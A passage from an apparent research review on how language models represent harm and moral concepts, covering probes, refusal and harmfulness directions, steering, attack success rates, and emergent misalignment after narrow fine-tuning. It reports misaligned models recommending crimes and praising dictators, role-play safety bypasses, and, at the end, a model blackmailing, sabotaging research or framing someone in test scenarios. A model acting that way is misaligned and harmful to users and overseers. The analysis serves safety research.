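*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests another candidate for a common component. Personas differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's default assistant character. The traits closest to that default included calm and methodical in Gemma, and patient and diplomatic in Llama. A direction averaged from such traits might mostly represent the assistant's usual manner, and ablating it could make a model stop behaving like an assistant without making it less virtuous.

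*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) measured cosines between the directions for five broad personality traits. Agreeableness had cosines of 0.334 with conscientiousness, 0.246 with extraversion, 0.373 with openness and −0.554 with neuroticism. If neuroticism is reversed into emotional stability, all four are positive, as they would be if desirable traits shared a component. Completely removing the shared components made the model less able to respond meaningfully to steering, so the study made directions orthogonal only when their cosine exceeded 0.5. If virtues behave the same way, steering with only the part of the vector specific to honesty might work worse than steering with the whole vector, even though the whole vector would also affect other virtues.

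## What has been measured for categories of harm

Studies of harm report a much larger shared component than studies of moral foundations do. In one, a single direction accounts for about 95 percent of the directions for 55 kinds of harm. Much of that overlap probably comes from the texts used to estimate the directions. Removing the shared direction hardly changed the model's behavior.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm in Llama

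Shah and colleagues trained a probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each probe to distinguish 10 harmful questions from 10 instructions in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. At every token of a prompt, the probes took as input the attention outputs, the vectors that each layer's attention heads add to the running activation.

The probes averaged 90 percent accuracy on the held-out tenth of the data. A tenth of 20 prompts is only two, so the test either covered very little text or, if the data was split by token, included prompts the probes were also trained on.

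Shah and colleagues then stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of orthogonal directions. The first direction's share of the total is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²).

In every layer except the second-to-last, this share was at least 95 percent. If the vectors have equal lengths and equal pairwise cosines, those cosines are about 0.95, compared with 0.26 for the moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B. This is close to what Reblitz-Richardson calls collapse. The small remainder did not follow the taxonomy, since Shah and colleagues' clusters of the directions matched CatQA's 11 categories no better than chance.

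The dominant direction may have little to do with harm. A direction that fits CatQA's tax planning questions as well as its questions about weapons and racial hatred is unlikely to represent harm in the everyday sense. All 55 probes were trained to separate CatQA questions from the same kind of harmless text, so they could have learned the style of the questions instead. Training on every token makes this more likely, because the opening words of a harmful question count as harmful before anything harmful has appeared, and a probe can classify those words correctly only by their style.

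The words that triggered the probes support the same conclusion. The probes for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 both gave some of their highest scores to "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". A sentence about a chef sharpening "cooking weapons" scored 0.92 for harm.

The probes performed worse on other data. Shah and colleagues combined them by taking the highest of the 55 scores, then tested the result on 100 harmful prompts from another collection and 100 school math problems. Accuracy averaged 65 percent across layers, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This should have been an easy test, because math problems are very different from harmful requests.

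### Is there a second harm direction?

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the attention outputs and then trained new probes, which still averaged 87 percent accuracy. The researchers suggest that each subcategory has more structure than one direction captures.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, got a very different result. He measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A direction fitted to 100 prompts of each kind averaged 0.982 across 12 small models. In the four chat models, he then removed the difference-in-means direction and fitted a new one. The average AUROC fell to 0.598, and two of the models scored close to the chance level of 0.5.

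The choice of direction could explain much of this disagreement. Removing the difference-in-means direction makes the harmful and harmless averages equal, and by the theorem in *LEACE* no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess on those texts. Removing a probe's weight vector usually leaves the averages different. For example, suppose harmful texts average (2, 2), harmless texts average (0, 0), and the probe direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves averages of (0, 2) and (0, 0), which a new probe can easily separate. The 87 percent therefore shows that the first probe did not use all the available information, but not that the model has a second representation of harm.

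### Ablation and steering

To test whether the shared direction affects behavior, Shah and colleagues edited the attention outputs at five of the model's 32 layers. They gave the model 100 harmful requests and had another model, Llama Guard 3, judge whether the responses were safe. They repeated the experiment in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The table gives the proportion of safe responses, then accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

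| Edit | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.61 |
| Dominant direction ablated | 0.91 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.62 |
| Whole subspace ablated | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.63 |

A change from 0.89 to 0.91 is two responses out of 100, which could easily be chance. The ablation also did not make the model less safe, although one might expect it to if the model needed this direction to recognize harmful requests.

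Steering, in which Shah and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the dominant direction, had a much larger effect. At the best strength, all of Llama's responses were safe, and its accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Steering also cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama from 94 to 50 percent. In Qwen, 92 of the 100 responses were safe before steering. Steering greatly reduced the number of harmful responses but did not eliminate them, and the attack still succeeded every time. Steering Llama's full activations instead of its attention outputs produced no consistent improvement.

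One reason for the difference is the size of the edit. Ablation removes only the component an activation already has along the direction, while steering can push that component well past zero. Suppose the component is 0.5 and the response changes only when it falls below −1. Ablation brings it to 0, which doesn't change the response. Subtracting 2 brings it to −1.5 and changes the response, even though the original component was too small to matter.

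Redundancy also weakens the effect of ablation but not of steering, as in the earlier example of refusal scores. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in language models, found that removing a single sparse autoencoder feature rarely changed a behavior known to depend on it, because other features could produce the same behavior. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the retrained probes recovered much of the information separating harmful from harmless prompts after an ablation.

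The layers that Shah and colleagues did not edit could also restore the component removed at the edited layers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked the projection onto a harm direction through the layers of a Llama-3.1-8B model. For harmful prompts, the projection was near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and was strongly positive in the late ones. Removing the component at layers 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24 therefore leaves the other layers many opportunities to rebuild it. Editing attention outputs leaves even more, because it does not remove what earlier layers have already added to the activation.

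Ablating a direction at every layer can work better. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing one direction throughout a model cut derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. For harm, ablation at every layer might require a different direction at each layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92 between self-harm directions in neighboring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between those in the first and last thirds of a model.

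It is also unclear what the successful steering did. A singular value decomposition finds an axis but does not determine which end is harmful. If the dominant direction pointed towards harmful texts, subtracting it should have made requests seem more innocent to the model. If it pointed the other way, subtracting it would have made requests seem more harmful and led the model to refuse them, and Llama Guard would count those refusals as safe. Shah and colleagues also report no comparison with random directions of the same strength, so some of the improvement could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

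### Seven kinds of harm during training

In a 2026 technical report, Maruyama and Pace followed harm directions through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using 39 published checkpoints that ran from the untrained model to the finished chat model. Their harmful prompts came from seven BeaverTails categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they computed a difference in means at layer 15 between 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 prompts from Alpaca. The general harm direction came from a balanced mixture of all seven categories.

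Violence and non-violent crime were consistently close to general harm, and financial crime and drug abuse often were. Discrimination was at an intermediate distance, hate speech was further away, and privacy violation was the furthest. These relations changed sharply in roughly the first thousand training steps and then stayed fairly stable. The main exception was that privacy violation and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The directions themselves also changed more during that stage than during any other, in every category.

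Maruyama and Pace found that the wording of the prompts could explain part of why this looks like a parent with some typical children and some less typical ones. Their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of around 0.9 or more even in the untrained model, which could not have learned anything about harm. Different words have different vectors before training, and that is enough to separate prompts about drugs from requests for recipes.

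To reduce this effect, a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary with the same meaning. In some categories, early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violation, it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained model, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained cues unrelated to anything the model had learned.

They got more plausible results with test sets in which each harmless prompt was a harmful one with the harmful content replaced. Detection was then near chance in the untrained model and generally improved with training. Rephrasing the harmless prompts made the early scores high again, because it introduced a new difference in sentence structure. Llorente-Saguer found an even simpler cue in the final punctuation. The harmful prompts in one popular collection all ended with a full stop, while Alpaca's instructions usually did not,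 so he removed the punctuation before fitting his directions.

The grouping of the categories has the same problem, since drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were already close together in the untrained model. BeaverTails labels also overlap, so some texts may have contributed to more than one category. If so, part of the similarity between the categories' directions would come from shared examples.

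Changes between copies of the model are stronger evidence because the texts stayed the same. The wording of privacy prompts cannot by itself explain why the privacy direction moved closer to the general harm direction during instruction tuning. The model may have learned to refuse both privacy violations and violence, which would bring their directions together without changing how either relates to harm.

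Maruyama and Pace also steered the finished model along directions taken from six stages of training. Half the evaluation prompts were harmful questions and half were harmless, and the unsteered model refused about 31 percent of all prompts. Directions from the earliest stages mostly made the model's output incoherent. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards had modest but predictable effects, and those taken after instruction tuning worked much better.

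Steering towards harm pushed the refusal rate very high, in some cases to nearly 100%, while steering away from harm lowered it only modestly. Maruyama and Pace take this asymmetry as a sign that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal. Part of the asymmetry arises because the refusal rate started at 31%, so it could rise by 69 percentage points but fall by only 31. Other cues may also trigger refusals, which could explain more of it.

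### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusal is a convenient measure of an edit's effect because it is easy to detect in the output. But a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or refuse a request it represents as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions.

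Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that a chat system adds after it. At the first position, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were close to those for harmful requests that it refused. At the second, they were close to those for harmless requests that it accepted. The first position therefore separated requests mainly by harmfulness, and the second mainly by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

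Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore put each request inside a question that asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly" for a request to make a cake, and subtracting it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No" for a dangerous request. The direction therefore affects the model's judgment of harm, even when the model has to answer affirmatively to judge a request harmful.

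Adding the refusal direction left the answer about the cake at "No", which Zhao and colleagues interpret as an unchanged judgment, but it also changed the answer about the dangerous request to "No". The direction seems to make words of refusal more likely whatever the question is, so we can learn little about the model's judgment from the answer about the cake. The experiment is better evidence for the effect of the harmfulness direction than for the claim that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged.

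Llorente-Saguer's measurements also support the separation. In four chat models, the direction from the prompt's tokens and the direction from the end of the formatting tokens were about 73 degrees apart at the same layer, a cosine of 0.29. He also found that harmful prompts were about as easy to detect in models that no longer refuse as in ordinary chat models.

Refusal is more uniform across categories than harmfulness, which matters for parent-level edits. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions could vary across risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal share a core of sparse autoencoder features and affect behavior as if they were one variable. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) describe earlier work in which steering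 along any of eleven refusal-category directions produced refusals about equally well.

If an edit makes a model refuse fraud requests and violence requests more often, a researcher cannot tell from refusal counts alone whether the edit changed a shared harm concept or only the decision to refuse. Asking the model whether a request could cause harm is a better test, and researchers can run it separately for each kind of harm. The distinction matters less to a developer who cares only about refusals, but then the edit does not need a hierarchy of harm concepts.

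Training may be able to reduce the separation. *HARC* (2026) extracts the two directions at the positions that Zhao and colleagues identified and trains models to couple them, so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusal. In a model trained this way, refusals might better indicate whether an edit had reached a harm concept.

### Kinds of harm with matched prompts

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) avoided the main weakness of the earlier comparisons by pairing every harmful prompt with a matching harmless one. For example, they paired a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with the same request about heirloom tomatoes, and a question about how to use a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund with one about how to file one's own. They wrote 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories, plus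 100 pairs drawn from all of them, and used only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

The activations came from the last token of the request in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mixed set gave a general harm vector g, and each category gave its own vector v. Ablating g from each v left a remainder r.

The remainder r is orthogonal to g by construction, so their orthogonality is not evidence for the geometry. Adding r to a harmless prompt is a more informative test. If the category were just general harm plus a topic, r should contain only the topic, and adding it should not make the prompt seem harmful.

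Park, Jeong and colleagues tested this with Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm. In some categories, adding r made the models more likely to call a harmless request harmful. The effect was largest for adult content and for the category that combines hate, harassment and violence. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation showed somewhat of an increase, while malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice showed little or none. The order of the categories by size of effect was very similar in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

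The prompt pairs may explain these differences. In the fraud example, both prompts are about tax refunds, an innocent topic. In the hate example, one prompt asks for a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman, and the other asks for a post celebrating the group's contributions. Part of what distinguishes hate from other harms is hostility, which is itself harmful. Thick concepts such as cruelty pose the same difficulty, because subtracting the general evaluation may not leave a neutral description.

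Refusals were less consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, refusals and judgments of harm also ranked the hate and illegal-activity remainders in opposite orders. Adding the hate remainder raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points, but Qwen refused only 1.0 percent of harmless requests. Adding the illegal-activity remainder raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points, and Qwen refused 7.1 percent.

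Adding most of the remainders at one layer also increased the activation's cosine with the general harm vector g in later layers, and did so more than adding random directions orthogonal to g. The effect usually peaked when the edit was in the middle-to-late layers. Concepts that are orthogonal at one layer can therefore still affect each other in later layers. If a developer ablated general harm at a single layer, the remainders for hate or violence might restore some of it later.

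This suggests that ablating the general (parent) vector would affect fraud more thoroughly than hate. Park, Jeong and colleagues did not test this, because they only added remainders to harmless prompts and never removed the general vector from harmful ones. They also scaled all the remainders in a model to the same length before adding them, so the results compare the directions' effects at equal strength, not how much each direction contributes to an ordinary harmful prompt.

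### How much of the shared component is harm?

Comparing the three main studies with the requirements for a fair test shows how much remains to be done.

| Requirement | Shah and colleagues | Maruyama and Pace | Park, Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts matched to each kind of harm | No | No | Yes |
| Parent estimated without the child being tested | No | No | No |
| Comparison with emotional texts or other norms | No | No | No |
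| Random directions as a control for edits | No | No | In one of three tests |
| Effects reported for each kind of harm | No | No | Yes, for child-specific parts |

Shah and colleagues used Alpaca for all their harmless texts, as did Maruyama and Pace, which gives every harm direction a common part unrelated to harm. Maruyama and Pace also made the parent from its children, so each child was bound to resemble it. These choices raise all the similarities, but they do not explain why some categories are closer to the parent than others, because the mixture was balanced and the harmless texts came from the same source. The differences between privacy violation and violence are therefore more credible than the overall level of similarity, though wording may account for some of them.

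In Gemma-2-9B-IT, Khindkar and Povarova found a cosine of 0.252 between the direction for harmful requests and the direction for questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. Both directions used the same neutral prompts as a baseline. They then trained a classifier to separate the two groups directly, without neutral prompts, and it succeeded. This confirms that the groups differ, but the positive cosine could still come from the shared baseline.

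The best evidence for a general harm direction comes from detection on new data. Llorente-Saguer fitted his directions to one harmful collection and Alpaca, then tested them on data that included two other harmful collections and 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The average AUROC was 0.982, which would be hard to explain by the style of a single collection. But he did not exclude any whole kind of harm from the fitting data, so a direction fitted without examples of fraud might still miss fraud.

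Nobody has yet combined matched prompts with a parent estimated from other categories. Park, Jeong and colleagues' data would be well suited to this. Each of the 11 categories could be left out in turn, with the parent estimated from the other ten. The financial-advice category would be a useful check because its harmful prompts, such as a plan to put all one's savings into a single meme stock, are reckless rather than malicious.

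### Training a model to concentrate harm

Training might create a convenient harm direction in a model that does not already have one. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called COCA (concept concentration), which is meant to gather information about harm into one linear subspace.

The paper begins with a theorem about erasure that is too strong as stated. According to the theorem, when the boundary between harmful and harmless activations is nonlinear, any edit that removes all information about harm must distort the activations more than replacing every activation with the same average would. But suppose one coordinate indicates whether a text is harmful, and another independently indicates whether it is in English or French. Setting the first coordinate to its average removes all information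 about harm and preserves the information about language. Still, a linear edit can leave information about harm that a nonlinear classifier could use.

COCA rewrites the training data. Yang and colleagues took 10,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails and 60,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4o rewrote the refusals for the harmful instructions, adding reasoning about the request, the names of any unsafe concepts in it and a check of those concepts before the refusal itself. For a question about hiding from the police, the named concepts are "evading law enforcement" and "illegal activities".

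Models were trained on the original or rewritten data using ReFT and LoFiT, two methods that learn small changes to activations. The table shows how often, on average, six kinds of attack got a model to answer harmful requests.

| Model and method | Original data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ReFT | 39.5% | 20.6% |
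| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoFiT | 40.0% | 16.9% |

Llama's average scores on math and coding hardly changed. Qwen's refusals of safe prompts fell from 32.8 to 21.2 percent, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. But the rewritten data helped only slightly with another method, which redirects harmful activations. With that method, 7.8 percent of attacks on Llama succeeded without the data and 7.0 percent with it.

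These results show that the rewritten data made models safer, but there is much less evidence that it concentrated harm into one subspace. Yang and colleagues' evidence for this is a plot in which harmful and helpful prompts separate more clearly at layer 16, and a proof about a simplified model. The proof concerns the covariance between activations and a harmful-or-harmless label, but for any label with two values, that covariance is a single vector proportional to the difference between the two groups' average activations, whether or not harm is concentrated. A direct test would be to remove that vector after training and check whether a classifier could still detect harm, and whether the model still handled each kind of harm differently.

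One of their comparisons is relevant to parent and child concepts. They replaced the specific concepts in the training data with a single general one, "violation of ethical guidelines", for every harmful request. All six kinds of attack succeeded more often against the model trained on this general concept than against the model trained to name the particular harm.

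## Whether training on one moral concept changes the others

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small, specialized dataset. If a model fine-tuned to do one narrow kind of harm starts doing unrelated kinds, the training must have changed something those kinds share. Models do this readily, so fine-tuning is a second source of evidence about a common parent, though what the kinds share need not be a concept of harm.

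### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This broad misbehavior largely disappeared in a control that presented the same kind of flawed code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

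The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on 8 questions they had selected, but only 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The educational control may also fail in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same two datasets, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

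Fine-tuning on bad advice has a stronger effect than fine-tuning on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and math, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one domain made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

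Whatever these concepts share is unlikely to be just the decision to refuse, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree. It may also be broader than harm, since a wrong answer in math is not a moral offense unless the model treats it as a sign that someone is deliberately misleading the user. Liga and colleagues' finding that one direction shifts both moral and non-moral judgments suggests a similarly broad parent concept.

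### General and narrow solutions

The earlier example of harm vectors shows why fine-tuning on one kind of harm might change how the model behaves on others. Suppose the vector for fraud is (3, 2, 0, 0), the vector for violence is (3, 0, 2, 0), and the model misbehaves when the dot product of its activation with a readout vector is high enough. Fine-tuning has to raise this dot product by 1 on texts about fraud. Three possible changes to the readout vector would each do this.

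| Change to the readout | Length of the change | Rise for fraud | Rise for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0, 0, 0), parent only | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1/2, 0, 0), fraud-specific part only | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| (3/13, 2/13, 0, 0), both | 0.28 | 1 | 0.69 |

The shortest change uses both coordinates. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches that change in this example because each training step on fraud adds a multiple of the fraud vector to the readout. The narrow solution requires a change almost twice as long, and nothing in a dataset about fraud favors it. A developer who wanted the narrow solution would have to add examples of the model behaving well on violence.

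The same arithmetic works whatever the first coordinate represents. If it stood for "a user is asking for advice", the effects of fine-tuning on bad medical advice would spread to other requests for advice, even if the model had no general concept of harm. Spreading is therefore evidence of a shared component, but we need other evidence to determine what that component represents.

Experiments so far suggest that real models learn the general solution more easily. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, looking for a run in which the model learned the task equally well but misbehaved less elsewhere. They found no strong example. This doesn't show that no such solution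 exists, because they searched only near the solutions that ordinary training reaches.

How far the effects of fine-tuning spread also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world with 96 combinations of domain and task, in which tasks had a misaligned variant. It fine-tuned models for only 8 steps on the misaligned variant of one task in one domain. For a hard task, the ratio of the effect in other domains to the effect in the trained domain grew from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of misaligned examples in pretraining rose from 32.5 to 100 percent. The effects of fine-tuning may therefore spread through connections the model already has, rather than through new ones.

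### A direction shared by misaligned models

If fine-tuning on different harms moves the same general component, the resulting models should have similar misalignment directions. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations of each misaligned model. They reported that the cosine similarities between directions from models trained on different datasets were mostly above 0.8.

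In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the datasets behind this result all consisted of people asking for advice. They repeated the measurement in Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B with other kinds of data. One dataset expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some datasets as code without changing the content, for example by turning medical advice into a function that returns it.

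| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

A general harm concept does not predict this pattern. The direction for dangerous medical advice is closer to the direction for liking bad recorder music, which harms nobody, than to the direction for the same medical advice written as code. The format of the training data seems to matter at least as much as how harmful it is. However, part of the gap could come from the answers used to compute the directions. Models fine-tuned on code tend to answer ordinary questions with code, which would add a code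 component to their directions.

Li and colleagues also tried removing one model's misalignment direction from another model. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, but ablating the direction from the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 percent. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so we would expect the second ablation to leave misalignment roughly unchanged. The code direction may contain something that normally reduces misalignment, or ablations of this size may disturb the model regardless of direction. Repeating the ablation with random directions would help separate these explanations.

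Their main result is that misalignment spreads unevenly. They took 822 prompts from real chats and measured how far each one lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such relation.

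That correlation is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. For the advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for misbehavior. But the same relation held for insecure code, where open-endedness could not explain it.

The result fits the arithmetic above, in which the score for violence rises because its vector has a large dot product with the vector for fraud. The score for a privacy violation with a vector of (0.5, 0, 0, 2) would rise by only 0.12 under the shortest change. If real harm concepts vary this much in their similarity to one another, fine-tuning on one will strongly affect some concepts and barely affect others.

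### Characters in the model

Betley and colleagues suggested that training on insecure code teaches the model to act as a malicious character. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the model's middle layer. They found the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, steered the model along each one, and kept the 10 with the strongest effect on misalignment.

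The strongest was the "toxic persona" latent. It was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on attempts to bypass a model's safety training through role-play. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Many of the other nine latents responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and descriptions of what not to do.

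Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the characters who would give it, because this makes the training examples more likely. Those characters also recommend crimes and admire dictators, so the model starts to do the same.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open models. Fine-tuning amplified latents for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and role-playing attacks, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering a single latent produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these latents, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

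The vocabulary words closest to the toxic persona latent's vector include "killing", "assault" and "executions", so the latent may represent violent subject matter as well as a kind of speaker. Steering GPT-4o towards this latent made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering it towards a sarcasm latent did increase factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control or violating privacy, and those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

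*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) objects that a change in latents after fine-tuning is a result of the training, not the cause of the misalignment. Steering the latents can produce misalignment without any fine-tuning, which partly answers the objection, but it does not show that fine-tuning has to work through them.

### Preventing the spread

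Nadaf tested that by identifying a set of directions before fine-tuning and removing them during it. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the answers were identical, any difference in their activations had to come from the description of the speaker. He repeated this in four domains, including code, and found four directions in each.

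On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the four domains' sets of directions was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. But his instructions described similar speakers in every domain, which could create some of this overlap. When he varied the style of writing instead, the overlap between domains was higher, at 0.801. The directions for recklessness were mostly distinct from those for style, with an overlap of 0.182.

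Next, he fine-tuned the model on bad advice and removed the shared directions from its activations at every step of training.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Shared directions removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, shared directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

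This is the best evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread through a component the model already had. Removing that component also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, as would happen if recklessness about medicine were mostly general recklessness applied to medicine. However, Nadaf judged both outcomes by similar alignment scores, so anything that made the model's answers better overall would have improved both. He also studied only one model.

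Timing made a large difference. When he removed the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. Editing the weights after fine-tuning to try to clear the directions did even less. Adding the directions back to the activations restored misalignment at the same strength as in the unedited model, and when he searched for them again, about 97 percent of what he found lay within the space he had tried to clear. A developer who ablated a general harm direction after training might find that the model could still use it.

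Steering a model away from misbehavior during training can also increase misbehavior. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. They suggest that subtracting the direction pushed the model below its normal value along that direction, and that training compensated by pushing it back up, a change that would remain once the steering stopped. The result comes from a single training run per condition, so it may not be reliable.

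### Harm, character or style

Correct and incorrect advice have the same format, but only training on incorrect advice made GPT-4o misaligned. Format, such as prose instead of code, therefore can't fully explain the misalignment, although it affects how far the misalignment spreads. It is harder to rule out that the model learned a broader habit of giving the opposite of the expected answer. Sarcasm, bad medical advice and a professed love of unpleasant music all fit this habit, which would also lead a model to recommend harmful acts such as robbing a bank.

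Li and colleagues argue against the character explanation. When they instructed models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had almost no relation to a prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. This suggests that fine-tuning does not just switch the model to an evil character on every prompt. But the correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma. The character explanation could also still hold if fine-tuning makes the model adopt the character more fully on prompts that resemble the training data.

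A malicious character is compatible with a general harm concept, because the character needs some way to tell which option is harmful in order to choose it in medicine, finance and politics. Training could leave the model's representation of harm intact and change only how the model uses it. In the earlier grid of honesty, dishonesty, kindness and cruelty, later layers would then favor negative values of the good-versus-bad coordinate instead of positive ones. This single change would affect all four concepts without moving any of their vectors.

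Asking the model whether a request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, would help distinguish these cases. A model that had lost its concept of harm should start answering incorrectly. A model playing a villain might still answer correctly, though it might also lie. Researchers could check for lying by measuring whether the harmfulness direction still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

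I expect character to explain more of the existing results than a change in the harm concept does, because the latents with the strongest effects respond to kinds of speakers.

 

### Good training that stays narrow

If bad conduct spreads through a shared component, good conduct should too, and sometimes it does. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct data after training on insecure code had misaligned it. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5 percent. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health data had apparently suppressed the general tendency toward misalignment but left more of the specific habit of writing insecure code.

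GPT-4o behaved well shortly before this experiment, so the correct data may only have restored an earlier state. Extending good behavior to new situations is harder. Kutasov and colleagues tried to do this with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of test scenarios. The scenarios gave the model a goal and a chance to advance it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

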